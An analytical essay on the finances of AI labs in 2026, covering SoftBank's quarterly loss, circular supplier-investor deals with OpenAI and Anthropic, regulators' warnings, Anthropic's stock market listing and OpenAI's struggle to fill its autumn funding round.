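SoftBank then reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion ($7.02 billion) for July to September 2026, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, links the loss to worries about AI investments. SoftBank's recorded gain on OpenAI was $45.0 billion at both the start and the end of the quarter, so the loss did not reflect a fall in OpenAI's recorded value.

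The largest cause SoftBank disclosed was a $3.7 billion loss on power-generation equipment for American data centres. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and then changed its plans, according to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). SoftBank may get up to $2.1 billion back as credit on future purchases, 凤凰网 reports.

SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled from a year earlier, to ¥462 billion, or about $2.9 billion. Some of these costs came from borrowing to buy OpenAI shares. But SoftBank had also borrowed for data centres and to acquire other companies, and its published figures do not break down the interest by purpose.

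Falling share prices added to the loss. Dow Jones mentions the online retailer Coupang, and 观点新媒体 also lists Intel and Arm, though Arm's share price does not affect SoftBank's reported profit because SoftBank consolidates Arm as a subsidiary. Intel probably added a lot to the loss. SoftBank owned 87 million Intel shares, which had gained $8.3 billion between April and June. By early August they had fallen from about $140 to about $101 each. If the price was still $101 at the end of September, SoftBank lost about $3.3 billion on them over the quarter.

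OpenAI's valuation does help explain why the result was so much worse than a year earlier. SoftBank made a net profit of ¥2.5 trillion in July to September 2025, so its result worsened by about ¥3.6 trillion. The earlier quarter included the ¥2.16 trillion gain on OpenAI, and the later one had nothing to replace it. Before tax, that gain equals about 60% of the change. SoftBank's profits can therefore fall when OpenAI's valuation stops rising, even if the valuation doesn't drop.

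SoftBank must pay interest whether or not its OpenAI shares rise, and the shares produce no cash unless it sells some. 凤凰网 describes SoftBank as relying on its holdings to gain value faster than it pays interest. Investors had become sceptical of that plan, and by November SoftBank's share price had fallen by more than half from its June peak.

If OpenAI completes its autumn round at $1.25 trillion, SoftBank could book a further gain of more than $40 billion, nearly doubling the total. SoftBank could then borrow more without exceeding its limit, but it might not use that money to buy more OpenAI shares. Goto, who had warned a year earlier about the risk of not investing, said that now was not the time to invest aggressively, citing falling share prices and more expensive credit.

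## Investors who are also suppliers

SoftBank's return on OpenAI depends on the price of OpenAI's shares. A cloud or chip company that invests in a lab can also profit from selling to it. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic on this basis, and Google has invested in Anthropic.

### Tracing $10 billion

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion in cash for new shares in an invented lab, at a post-money valuation of $100 billion. The lab agrees to spend $10 billion on the cloud company's servers over four years. Each dollar of these sales costs the cloud company 60 cents to deliver. In billions of dollars:

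| Event | Cloud company records | Lab records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share purchase | Cash −10, investment +10 | Cash +10, shareholders' equity +10 |
| Signing of the cloud contract | Future orders of 10, no sale yet | Purchase commitment of 10, no cost yet |
| Each of the next four years | Sales of 2.5, costs of 1.5 | Compute costs of 2.5, cash −2.5 |
| New round at a pre-money valuation of $200 billion | Unrealised gain of 10 | Only the cash from the new buyers |

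Over the four years, the cloud company pays out $10 billion, gets it back as sales and spends $6 billion on providing the service. It reports $4 billion of gross profit but has $6 billion less cash than it started with. In effect, it has bought a tenth of the lab with computing that cost it $6 billion to supply.

The cloud company cannot make a lasting profit just by sending money round this loop. If the lab fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company loses $6 billion overall. But it reports the sales first, as part of its operating income, and any loss on the shares comes later and appears elsewhere in its accounts. An investor who values the cloud company at nine times revenue, roughly the multiple for the largest technology companies, would value it $22.5 billion higher because of the extra $2.5 billion in yearly sales.

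Under American accounting rules, a supplier that pays a customer more for shares than they are worth generally has to treat the excess as a discount on its own products. If the lab's shares were worth only $8 billion, the cloud company should report $8 billion of sales over the four years instead of $10 billion. The rule is hard to apply to a private lab, because the price the supplier paid may be the best available evidence of what the shares are worth.

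### The main deals

The table shows what each supplier has invested or promised, and what the lab has agreed to buy. Some purchases are measured by the electrical power the data centres draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Supplier and lab | Investment | Lab's purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion promised, of which $11.6 billion paid by September 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services, agreed in October 2025 |
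| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion, paid in 2026 | $38 billion of cloud services, agreed in 2025, and $100 billion more, agreed in 2026 |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion of shares; a $105 billion guarantee | Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion of notes; $10 billion of shares in 2026 | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google and Anthropic | About $3 billion before 2026; $10 billion in 2026; up to $30 billion more | Google chips and cloud services |
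| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | Up to one gigawatt of Nvidia-based capacity |

InterCapital gives the size of Anthropic's contract with Amazon, and *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) gives Google's investment for 2026. Baker counts only $5 billion from Amazon that year. The other $5 billion was presumably Amazon's part of the May round, which *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) mentions. Anthropic ordered up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom, according to its announcement of that round, which the Singaporean state fund GIC also published.

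The labs have promised to spend far more than these suppliers have invested. OpenAI received $50 billion from Amazon and agreed to buy $138 billion of Amazon's services. Rijo puts Anthropic's compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion. The three companies had invested at most about $36 billion in Anthropic before its listing, or 13% of the contracts' value. Business partners also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the listing. Even if all of that came from the same three companies, their total investment would cover less than a quarter of the contracts. Anthropic would need the rest from customers, other investors or lenders.

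These purchases are difficult to trace in the suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Amazon and Google report their deals with Anthropic, the two largest, only within bigger totals in their filings. SpaceX's smaller contract is easier to find because its prospectus lists Anthropic's payment of $1.25 billion a month.

### Cash, credit and promises

Headline investment figures often combine different kinds of support, such as cash and computing credit. Cash is the most useful to a lab because the lab can spend it on salaries or on a competing supplier's chips. A lab can spend computing credit only with the company that grants it. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment from that year, and that a large part of the investment took the form of cloud computing.

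Credit costs the supplier less than its face value. In the invented example, $10 billion of credit would cost the cloud company $6 billion to provide, or less if its servers would otherwise sit idle. The lab's valuation would still include the investment as $10 billion of new money.

Broadcom has agreed to finance Anthropic by letting it defer the rent on chips. Rijo describes a contract under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes as payment for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so each $1 billion of notes would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at the lower rate, or $1.90 billion at the higher one. Broadcom can presumably count the rent as revenue before Anthropic has paid it in cash.

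Investors provide other funding only if the lab reaches a milestone. Google, for example, can set revenue targets for its further $30 billion, and some of Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity figures in the public contracts, so outsiders cannot judge how likely it is to reach them.

A guarantee gives the lab no money at all, but it can persuade a lender or a data-centre owner to deal with a company that loses money. In July 2026, press reports put Nvidia's planned financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, but the contract signed in August was a guarantee of $105 billion, according to Francis (2026), in *Is there an AI bubble?*

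An earlier Nvidia plan also shrank. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. Critics objected immediately, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). Nvidia ended up buying $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's March 2026 round.

### The charge of circular financing

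Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Baker argues that Amazon and Google helped Anthropic pay for their services both by giving it money directly and by lending support that made other investors more willing to buy its shares. Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, but thinks investors should know how much of the spending began with the suppliers.

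The effects can build on each other even if the lab gains no new customers. A supplier's investment helps the lab buy more compute, which raises the supplier's sales. If the investment also raises the lab's share price, the supplier books a gain on the shares it already owns. Higher sales and profits may then raise the supplier's share price and make it easier to invest again.

Nvidia is the most exposed to this criticism. Francis reports that its shareholdings in customers were worth $99 billion in late July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Its revenue for the quarter was $96.2 billion. Some of the $92 billion increase presumably came from rising share prices. Even if Nvidia had invested the full amount in cash and its customers had spent it all on Nvidia's products, those orders would equal about 24% of a year's sales at that quarter's rate. By this measure, most of its sales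 did not depend on its own investments, though the calculation leaves out loans and guarantees.

Baker predicted that demand for Nvidia's chips would fall sharply if a new chief executive were less willing to finance customers. Roach (2026) recounts in *Meet Your Overlords* that Nvidia lost about $900 billion of market value in a week in November after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left. CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips, each lost more than 20%. When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, it gained more than $950 billion in a day. These swings seem to fit Baker's prediction, but they can't show how much Nvidia's financing is worth, because Huang matters to the company for many other reasons and Reuters had also reported that American regulators were examining its accounting.

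The usual reply to the charge is that sellers have long financed their customers. Car makers lend people money to buy cars, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier may also understand a customer's prospects better than a bank does. Such financing works if the customer earns enough to pay for the product. A car loan is sound if the borrower has a salary, even though the car maker's own money pays for the car at first. For an AI lab, the equivalent of a salary is revenue from the people and businesses that use its models.

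Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they can influence what it buys through the contracts that accompany their investments.

### Whether outside customers pay

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers exceeded its spending on compute by $14.4 billion.

Some of Anthropic's customers might also be its suppliers or investors. But even if the five largest were all investors buying Claude to support the company, revenue without the $8.3 billion they paid would still exceed the cost of compute by about $6 billion. The 44% of sales made through cloud marketplaces does not greatly affect this conclusion, because the cloud provider is usually passing on money from a business that wanted to use Claude.

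If Anthropic still has as much of its investors' money as Mowshowitz estimates, money from Amazon and Google has paid for at most a small part of the compute it has used so far. But the larger contracts cover future years, and Anthropic will need much higher sales to pay for them.

OpenAI does much worse, because its customers cover only about half of its costs and investors pay for the rest. Amazon and Nvidia had promised $80 billion of the $122 billion in its March round, about two-thirds. OpenAI therefore relies on companies that sell it compute, or the chips that provide it, to fund a large part of its spending beyond its revenue.

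OpenAI's revenue is real, even though some of its investors are also its suppliers. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and Amazon's investment does not count as OpenAI's revenue. When suppliers invest in OpenAI and OpenAI buys from them, the arrangement affects the suppliers' sales more than OpenAI's. If OpenAI could spend only what its customers pay, it would have to cut its costs by half, and much of the cut would come from compute.

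The test can also miss investor money that reaches a lab through its customers. A software start-up may use venture capital to pay for Claude or ChatGPT. The lab correctly records this as revenue from an outside customer, but the start-up will stop paying if it runs out of money before finding customers of its own. Neither lab publishes how much of its revenue comes from such start-ups.

### The telecoms equipment makers

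Investors often compare these deals with the lending by telecoms equipment makers around 2000. New phone and internet companies were building networks that their sales could not pay for. Manufacturers such as Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent them money to buy equipment and reported the purchases as sales. By late 2000, Lucent had committed about $8.1 billion to customer financing, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion.

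Many of the borrowers went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them. One was Winstar, an American company that provided wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, and Winstar failed in April 2001. In 2009 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that Lucent had pushed Winstar to buy equipment before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its quarterly sales targets.

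Lucent set aside more than $2 billion in its 2001 financial year to cover losses on customers' loans and unpaid bills. Falling sales did more damage. Annual revenue dropped from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, a fall about twice as large as the most Lucent could have lost on the loans. Customer financing caused only part of this fall, because telecoms companies that had borrowed nothing from Lucent also cut their spending.

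Lucent's commitments equalled about 28% of its revenue for 2000. Nvidia's shareholdings equalled about 26% of its annualised July-quarter sales, or 53% including the $105 billion guarantee. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia's figure includes share-price gains and Lucent's includes loans that customers had not yet drawn. But it suggests that Nvidia's exposure is at least as large relative to its business.

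Winstar defaulted on its loan from Lucent, but a lab cannot default on shares it has sold to Amazon or Nvidia. Winstar and many similar companies also had too few customers to cover their costs, while Anthropic's revenue exceeds its compute costs. Broadcom's notes and Nvidia's guarantee are closer to Lucent's lending, because the supplier is either owed money by the lab or must pay if the lab runs short. The comparison with Lucent is therefore more worrying for OpenAI than for Anthropic, and will become more relevant to both if suppliers lend to the labs instead of buying their shares.

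### Warnings from the IMF and central banks

Between late 2025 and late 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) became more worried about these links. Its October 2025 warning was about share prices, which it feared could fall suddenly if AI investments failed to produce the expected returns, according to the Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). In April 2026, the IMF noted that some AI firms relied increasingly on circular financing but judged the effect on financial stability to be modest.

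By October 2026, the IMF had examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The companies that received the investments owed about $320 billion of the debt (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). The share purchases and that debt gave them about $620 billion, or 44% of what they had promised to spend.

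The IMF called the main danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that a supplier's investment loses value at the same time as its sales fall. Suppose the lab in the invented deal fails after two years. The cloud company loses the $5 billion of sales it still expected, and its $10 billion of shares become worthless. A company that was only a supplier or only an investor would have just one of these losses.

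In November, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing among AI companies at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). That is close to the $950 billion of shares and debt in the October review.

Central banks have published larger figures, but these cover much more than circular deals. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, put AI companies' off-balance-sheet obligations at more than $3 trillion and warned that complex financing makes it harder to see who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Roach cites a European Central Bank estimate of more than $4 trillion for similar commitments, and a Bank of England total of just over $4 trillion that also includes ordinary debt.

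The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and expects it to make stress more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to others. It also found that recent market swings had spread little so far and that the British financial system had coped well.

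## What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing opened its shares to many more potential buyers than its private rounds, in which several investors were also its suppliers. It also gave existing shareholders a market where they can sell, which is how most of them will eventually turn unrealised gains into cash.

### Who received the money

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each. Of these, 956 million were new and the seven co-founders sold the other 24 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*.

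Two further sales followed at the same price. The underwriters, the banks that ran the offering, used their full option to buy 147 million more new shares. Seven business partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC) bought another 313 million new shares privately. The table uses the totals before fees that Anthropic announced on 20 November.

| Sale | Shares | Amount | Who received it |
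| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares in the initial offering | 956 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares in the initial offering | 24 million | $2.0 billion | Co-founders |
| New shares under the underwriters' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| New shares sold privately to partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion | $117.6 billion to Anthropic |

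The public offering raised $93.5 billion, including the underwriters' option. Reports that the listing raised more than $100 billion are therefore right only if they include the private sale.

Strong demand let Anthropic raise more money than it had planned. The day before pricing, it intended to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the middle of that range, it would have raised $59 billion. Dina reports that investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, and Anthropic raised the price and added 155 million new shares. The co-founders sold the number of shares they had planned to sell.

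### Price rises after the sale

Once trading starts, a buyer's money goes to the seller, who is usually another investor. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At around $100 a share, buyers paid roughly $85 billion, which was more than Anthropic had raised in its initial offering the day before, but none of their payments went to the company.

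The next table shows the share price over the first two weeks. The narrower value counts the 13.4 billion shares that existed after the listing, and the wider value counts the roughly 18 billion used to calculate the $1.5 trillion valuation.

| | Price | Change from offer | Narrower value | Wider value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | – | $1.11 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
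| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% | $1.49 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% | $1.30 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | +6% | $1.18 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | −11% | $0.99 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | +46% | $1.62 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The two counts explain most of the disagreement between reports of the first day. Constantin (2026) put the company's value at more than $2 trillion in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, while Bhuiyan (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. The last two prices come from 快科技's Chinese report *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026).

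At the first day's close, Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $190 billion more than at the offer price. By 4 December, the price was 45% above the offer and the gain was about $500 billion, all of which belonged to the shareholders.

The first-day rise suggests that Anthropic could have charged more. Selling the same new shares to the public at $97.17 would have raised another $15.6 billion. The buyers in the offering got that gain instead, at the expense of the older owners. But Anthropic could not have known where the price would settle, and six days after the first trade those buyers had a loss.

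The underwriters' option may have affected that fall. In most listings, the banks sell the extra shares at the start, before they own them. If the price drops below the offer, they buy the shares they owe on the open market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy them from the company. Anthropic's underwriters had bought all 147 million extra shares from the company by the second day. That removed a possible source of demand, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) points out. The shares fell below $83 on 24 November. The missing support was probably a small factor, since 147 million shares is less than an average day's trading. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blames rising interest rates on government bonds, the company's lack of profit and its two classes of shares.

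### From a paper gain to cash

Most of Anthropic's existing holders could not sell right away. Before a listing, a company's existing holders usually sign lock-up agreements, promising the underwriters not to sell for some months, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. Anthropic's agreements covered about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that could still be issued through options, staff awards and convertible notes.

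Anthropic is releasing these shares in stages. Current and former staff, and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million on the first day. MarketWatch lists further releases of 303 million shares on 15 December, 303 million on 5 January, and 353 million each on 19 January and 2 February. By then, about 2.75 billion shares could be trading, compared with the 1.13 billion in the offering. Another 1.7 billion will follow shortly after the company reports its annual results, and the rest over the following year. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring, according to an Associated Press report cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

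Securities law may also require staff whom a private company paid in unregistered shares to hold them for 90 days after the prospectus, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, a template by the law firm Cooley. A company can avoid this by registering the shares, as Anthropic presumably did for the shares staff could sell on the first day.

Holders who wait to sell risk a fall in the price. Shares in the chip maker Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its listing, and employees who kept theirs lost out, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. An Anthropic employee's locked-up shares lost a third of their value between the first trade and the low on 25 November, then regained all of it by 3 December.

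Even after their lock-ups end, the largest holders may be unable to sell quickly without pushing the price down. Amazon held about 1.9 billion shares at the listing. Investors traded 2.3 billion Anthropic shares in the first ten sessions, including about 160 million a day after the first session. If Amazon limited its sales to a tenth of that daily volume to avoid pushing the price down too far, it would need about six months to sell everything. Other investors would probably notice, and some would sell first, which would lower the price Amazon got.

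In the United States, individuals generally owe tax on a gain when they sell. The top federal rate is 23.8% on shares held for more than a year, and California adds up to 13.3%. At those rates, a co-founder who paid almost nothing for a share and sold it at $83 could owe about $31 and keep $52. A company such as Amazon pays 21% in federal tax on its gain. Employees who paid income tax when they received their shares owe tax at the sale only on any rise since then. If the price falls while their shares are locked up, they may have paid tax on value they never receive.

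A listing may realise only a small part of a shareholder's gain. The co-founders sold $2 billion of shares, or 1.4% of a holding worth about $140 billion at the offer price. That total is based on Inquisitr's estimate that the 80% they plan to donate is worth $112 billion. American donors generally owe no tax on the gain in shares they give away, so most of the co-founders' gain may never become taxable income for them. The charities that receive the shares will have to find buyers for them.

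### How far the listing confirmed the private price

In May, investors paid $589.01 for an Anthropic share. The number of shares has since grown about tenfold, apparently because the company split each one into ten, so the May price is equivalent to about $59 now. The offer price of $83 was 41% higher. Anthropic's valuation rose more than its share price, by 55% from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, because the company had also issued new shares.

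The offer price was still a quarter below the $2 trillion that investors had expected over the summer, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology and other companies, had fallen 13% since early October. A 13% fall would have reduced $2 trillion to $1.74 trillion, so the weak market may explain about half of the shortfall. Slower sales growth in the third quarter probably explains some of the rest.

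A public price is better evidence of a company's value than a private one. Many more people can act on their opinion of the company, including individuals, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Investors who think the shares are too expensive can also bet against them by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Buyers had audited annual accounts and a long list of risks to read, and they still paid more than the May investors had. Even the low of $73.85 was 25% above the May price. They paid this even though the market was falling, with American share indexes reaching seven-month lows on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

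The stronger objection is that public investors bought only 8.4% of the existing shares, or about 6% of the wider count. A few eager buyers can therefore set the price for every share, as in a private round, and anyone betting against the company may find shares scarce and expensive to borrow. Orders for seven times the shares on offer are also weaker evidence than they seem, because investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order.

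Between 25 November and 3 December, the share price rose 64%, adding more than $600 billion to the narrower value, although Anthropic had filed no new results. 快科技 partly attributes the swings to the small number of shares available. News that Anthropic was backing a new American encryption standard also helped, but it can hardly explain such a large rise.

MarketWatch columnist Michael Kramer expects the locked-up shares to weigh on the price as holders become free to sell. The shares released on 15 December equal only about two days' trading at the recent pace, but those released after the annual results equal more than ten. The dates are public, though, so buyers in early December should already have allowed for them, and many holders may keep their shares. Funds that copy the Nasdaq 100 would also have to buy Anthropic's shares if it joined the index, which the German report *IPO-Absturz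 vergessen* (2026) predicts will happen soon.

So the listing is good evidence for the May price, since thousands of buyers with better information paid more. It is much weaker evidence for any particular valuation of the whole company, whether $1.5 trillion or $2.2 trillion. A price that held after most of the locked-up shares could be sold would be better evidence.

### Public accounts and a daily price

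As a listed company, Anthropic must publish accounts every quarter. Until its prospectus came out in October, outsiders relied mostly on leaked figures and the run rates the company chose to announce. They can now compare each run rate with the revenue that follows, and see whether compute costs are rising faster than sales. A bad quarter will be public within weeks, whereas a private company might keep it quiet until its next funding round.

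A daily market price changes how shareholders value their stakes. Amazon previously waited for a funding round before revaluing its Anthropic shares, but it will presumably now use the market price at the end of each quarter. A $10 move in the share price changes the value of its stake by about $19 billion. Amazon's non-voting shares generally convert into ordinary shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so the market price is a reasonable guide to their value.

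Employees paid in shares also notice at once when the price falls, whereas a private company's official price may not change for months.

### Easier access to money

Anthropic can now sell new shares without finding a lead investor and negotiating special rights. After a year of filing its reports on time, a large listed company can register shares in advance and sell them within days when the price suits it. It can also sell convertible bonds to a much wider range of investors.

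Lenders benefit from the public accounts and a price they can check. Listed shares are also better security for a loan to an investor, because a lender can sell them if the borrower fails to repay. SoftBank had to offer its own guarantee to borrow against private OpenAI shares.

But a listed company also depends on its share price on the day it sells new shares. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have had to issue 413 million shares at the price on 3 December, or 677 million at the low eight days earlier. A company with plenty of cash can wait for a better price, but one about to run out has to accept whatever buyers offer.

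### The bills that remain

The listing did not change Anthropic's contracts for compute. The $117.6 billion from the listing, plus the cash and available credit Anthropic had at the end of September, comes to about $264 billion before fees. That is about 30% of the $895.4 billion it had committed to spend on compute and infrastructure, a total that Rijo takes from the November filing.

The commitments are also still growing. In late October, Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion, based on the first public prospectus, and expected Anthropic to need more. If Rijo's figure covers the same commitments, the total rose between the two filings by about as much as the public offering later raised.

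Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash before the listing, so it may not need the new money to cover losses. If it instead burned cash at the rate OpenAI expects for 2026, $45 billion a year, $117.6 billion would last about two years and seven months.

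## What happens when investors hold back

In November 2026 Anthropic raised more money than it had planned. OpenAI spent the same autumn trying to fill a much smaller round.

### OpenAI's autumn round

In September OpenAI began seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report based on six sources and relayed in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Some investors objected to the valuation. On 22 October news broke that OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, while still hoping to raise up to $30 billion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue were to lead the round, and that OpenAI wanted signatures by the end of the following week.

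At that deadline, on 30 October, some investors committed less than they had planned, and OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Investors wired about $11 billion on 6 November, and OpenAI hoped for up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By 1 December it was struggling to raise the rest and had given investors more time.

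Investor demand fell short, but this was not a down round, in which a company sells new shares at a lower price than in the previous round. OpenAI's post-money valuation in March was $852 billion. The investors who wired the $11 billion paid the autumn price, which valued the company about 47% higher, at $1.25 trillion. Reports disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but in a $20 billion round that changes the valuation by less than 2%.

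OpenAI could probably have filled the round by accepting a lower valuation. At a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion, new investors would have received 2.0% of the company for $20 billion, compared with 1.6% at $1.25 trillion. The difference is small, so dilution alone hardly explains why OpenAI kept to its price. A lower price would also have set a lower value for every existing share, including those held by staff, and a lower starting point for the listing OpenAI plans for the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion anyway unless the mood around AI improves.

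### Investors' reasons and OpenAI's replies

Investors complained about OpenAI's price, how fast it spends and how little of its accounts they could see. Several compared it with Anthropic, which had just listed at $1.5 trillion with a far smaller operating loss. OpenAI's price was 17% below Anthropic's. "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another," said an investor in both companies, quoted in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

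Some complaints were about how OpenAI ran the sale. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that backers were irritated that OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Critics also distrusted its annualised figures, unsurprisingly, since the best-known one had fallen by about $20 billion in October. A financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest and described a lot of pressure on existing investors.

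Share prices also fell across the industry that autumn, so some of the reluctance had little to do with OpenAI. One investor told the Financial Times that the air had come out of the bubble, Landymore reports. But Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public in the same weeks, so the falling market is unlikely to explain most of the $9 billion gap.

OpenAI responded by citing its growth in the third quarter and the 1.2 billion people who use its products each week. It told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure looks safe, since OpenAI had sales of about $22 billion in the first nine months and three more at November's flat run rate would add $12.5 billion. To meet the 2027 forecast, sales would have to average more than twice November's rate, so an investor who takes the plateau seriously has good reason to doubt it.

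### How long OpenAI's cash lasts

A company's runway is its cash divided by its yearly burn. One unnamed source put OpenAI's cash at $130 billion in early December. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays, in Chinese, a report that the company had more than $100 billion at the end of September. The two figures are consistent, because SoftBank and the autumn investors have paid in another $21 billion since then.

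OpenAI's cash burn is uneven over the year. In February the company had forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, and it burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. To reach $45 billion for the year, it would have to burn an average of $13.8 billion in each of the remaining three quarters, an annual rate of $55 billion.

| Yearly burn | Basis | How long $130 billion lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
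| $40 billion | OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | 3.3 years |
| $45 billion | OpenAI's forecast for 2026 | 2.9 years |
| $55 billion | Average pace since April 2026 | 2.4 years |
| $90 billion | Twice the 2026 forecast | 1.4 years |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. The 2027 forecast assumes $105 billion of revenue, so OpenAI would be $55 billion short if sales stayed at $50 billion a year. With a gross margin of 33%, serving fewer customers than planned would save about $37 billion of that, and the burn would rise to $58 billion. If OpenAI had already committed to paying for the compute and could save nothing, the burn would be $95 billion.

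OpenAI's plans require more cash than it now has. In a July presentation, the company projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If that total still holds, subtracting the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves an outflow of $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would end 2027 with around $86 billion, run out in spring 2029, and need to raise another $107 billion to reach the end of 2030.

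To raise $107 billion in one round, OpenAI's owners would have to give up 7.9% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, 11% at $852 billion and 21% at $400 billion. OpenAI could survive any of these dilutions if investors were willing to buy the shares. The $9 billion missing from the autumn round would cover only about ten weeks of cash burn at the 2026 rate, so it matters mainly as evidence of what investors will do when OpenAI asks for much more.

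A company also can't safely wait until its cash is nearly gone, because investors who know it urgently needs money will demand a low price or special rights. If OpenAI wants to negotiate with a year's cash in hand, a runway of 2.9 years gives it a little under two years to raise more.

### Compute already ordered

Both labs have signed purchase commitments (promises to pay for future goods or services), mostly for compute. A runway calculation based on the current burn rate leaves out any increase in these payments.

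Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion in its filing of 10 November, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The next table divides them by date, assuming that the filing's total up to 2030 includes the first year. The last column shows the yearly revenue needed to cover the payments. In the third quarter, Anthropic's other costs, excluding donations and pay in shares, took about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 73 cents for compute.

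| Period | Committed | Average per year | Yearly revenue needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $97 billion |
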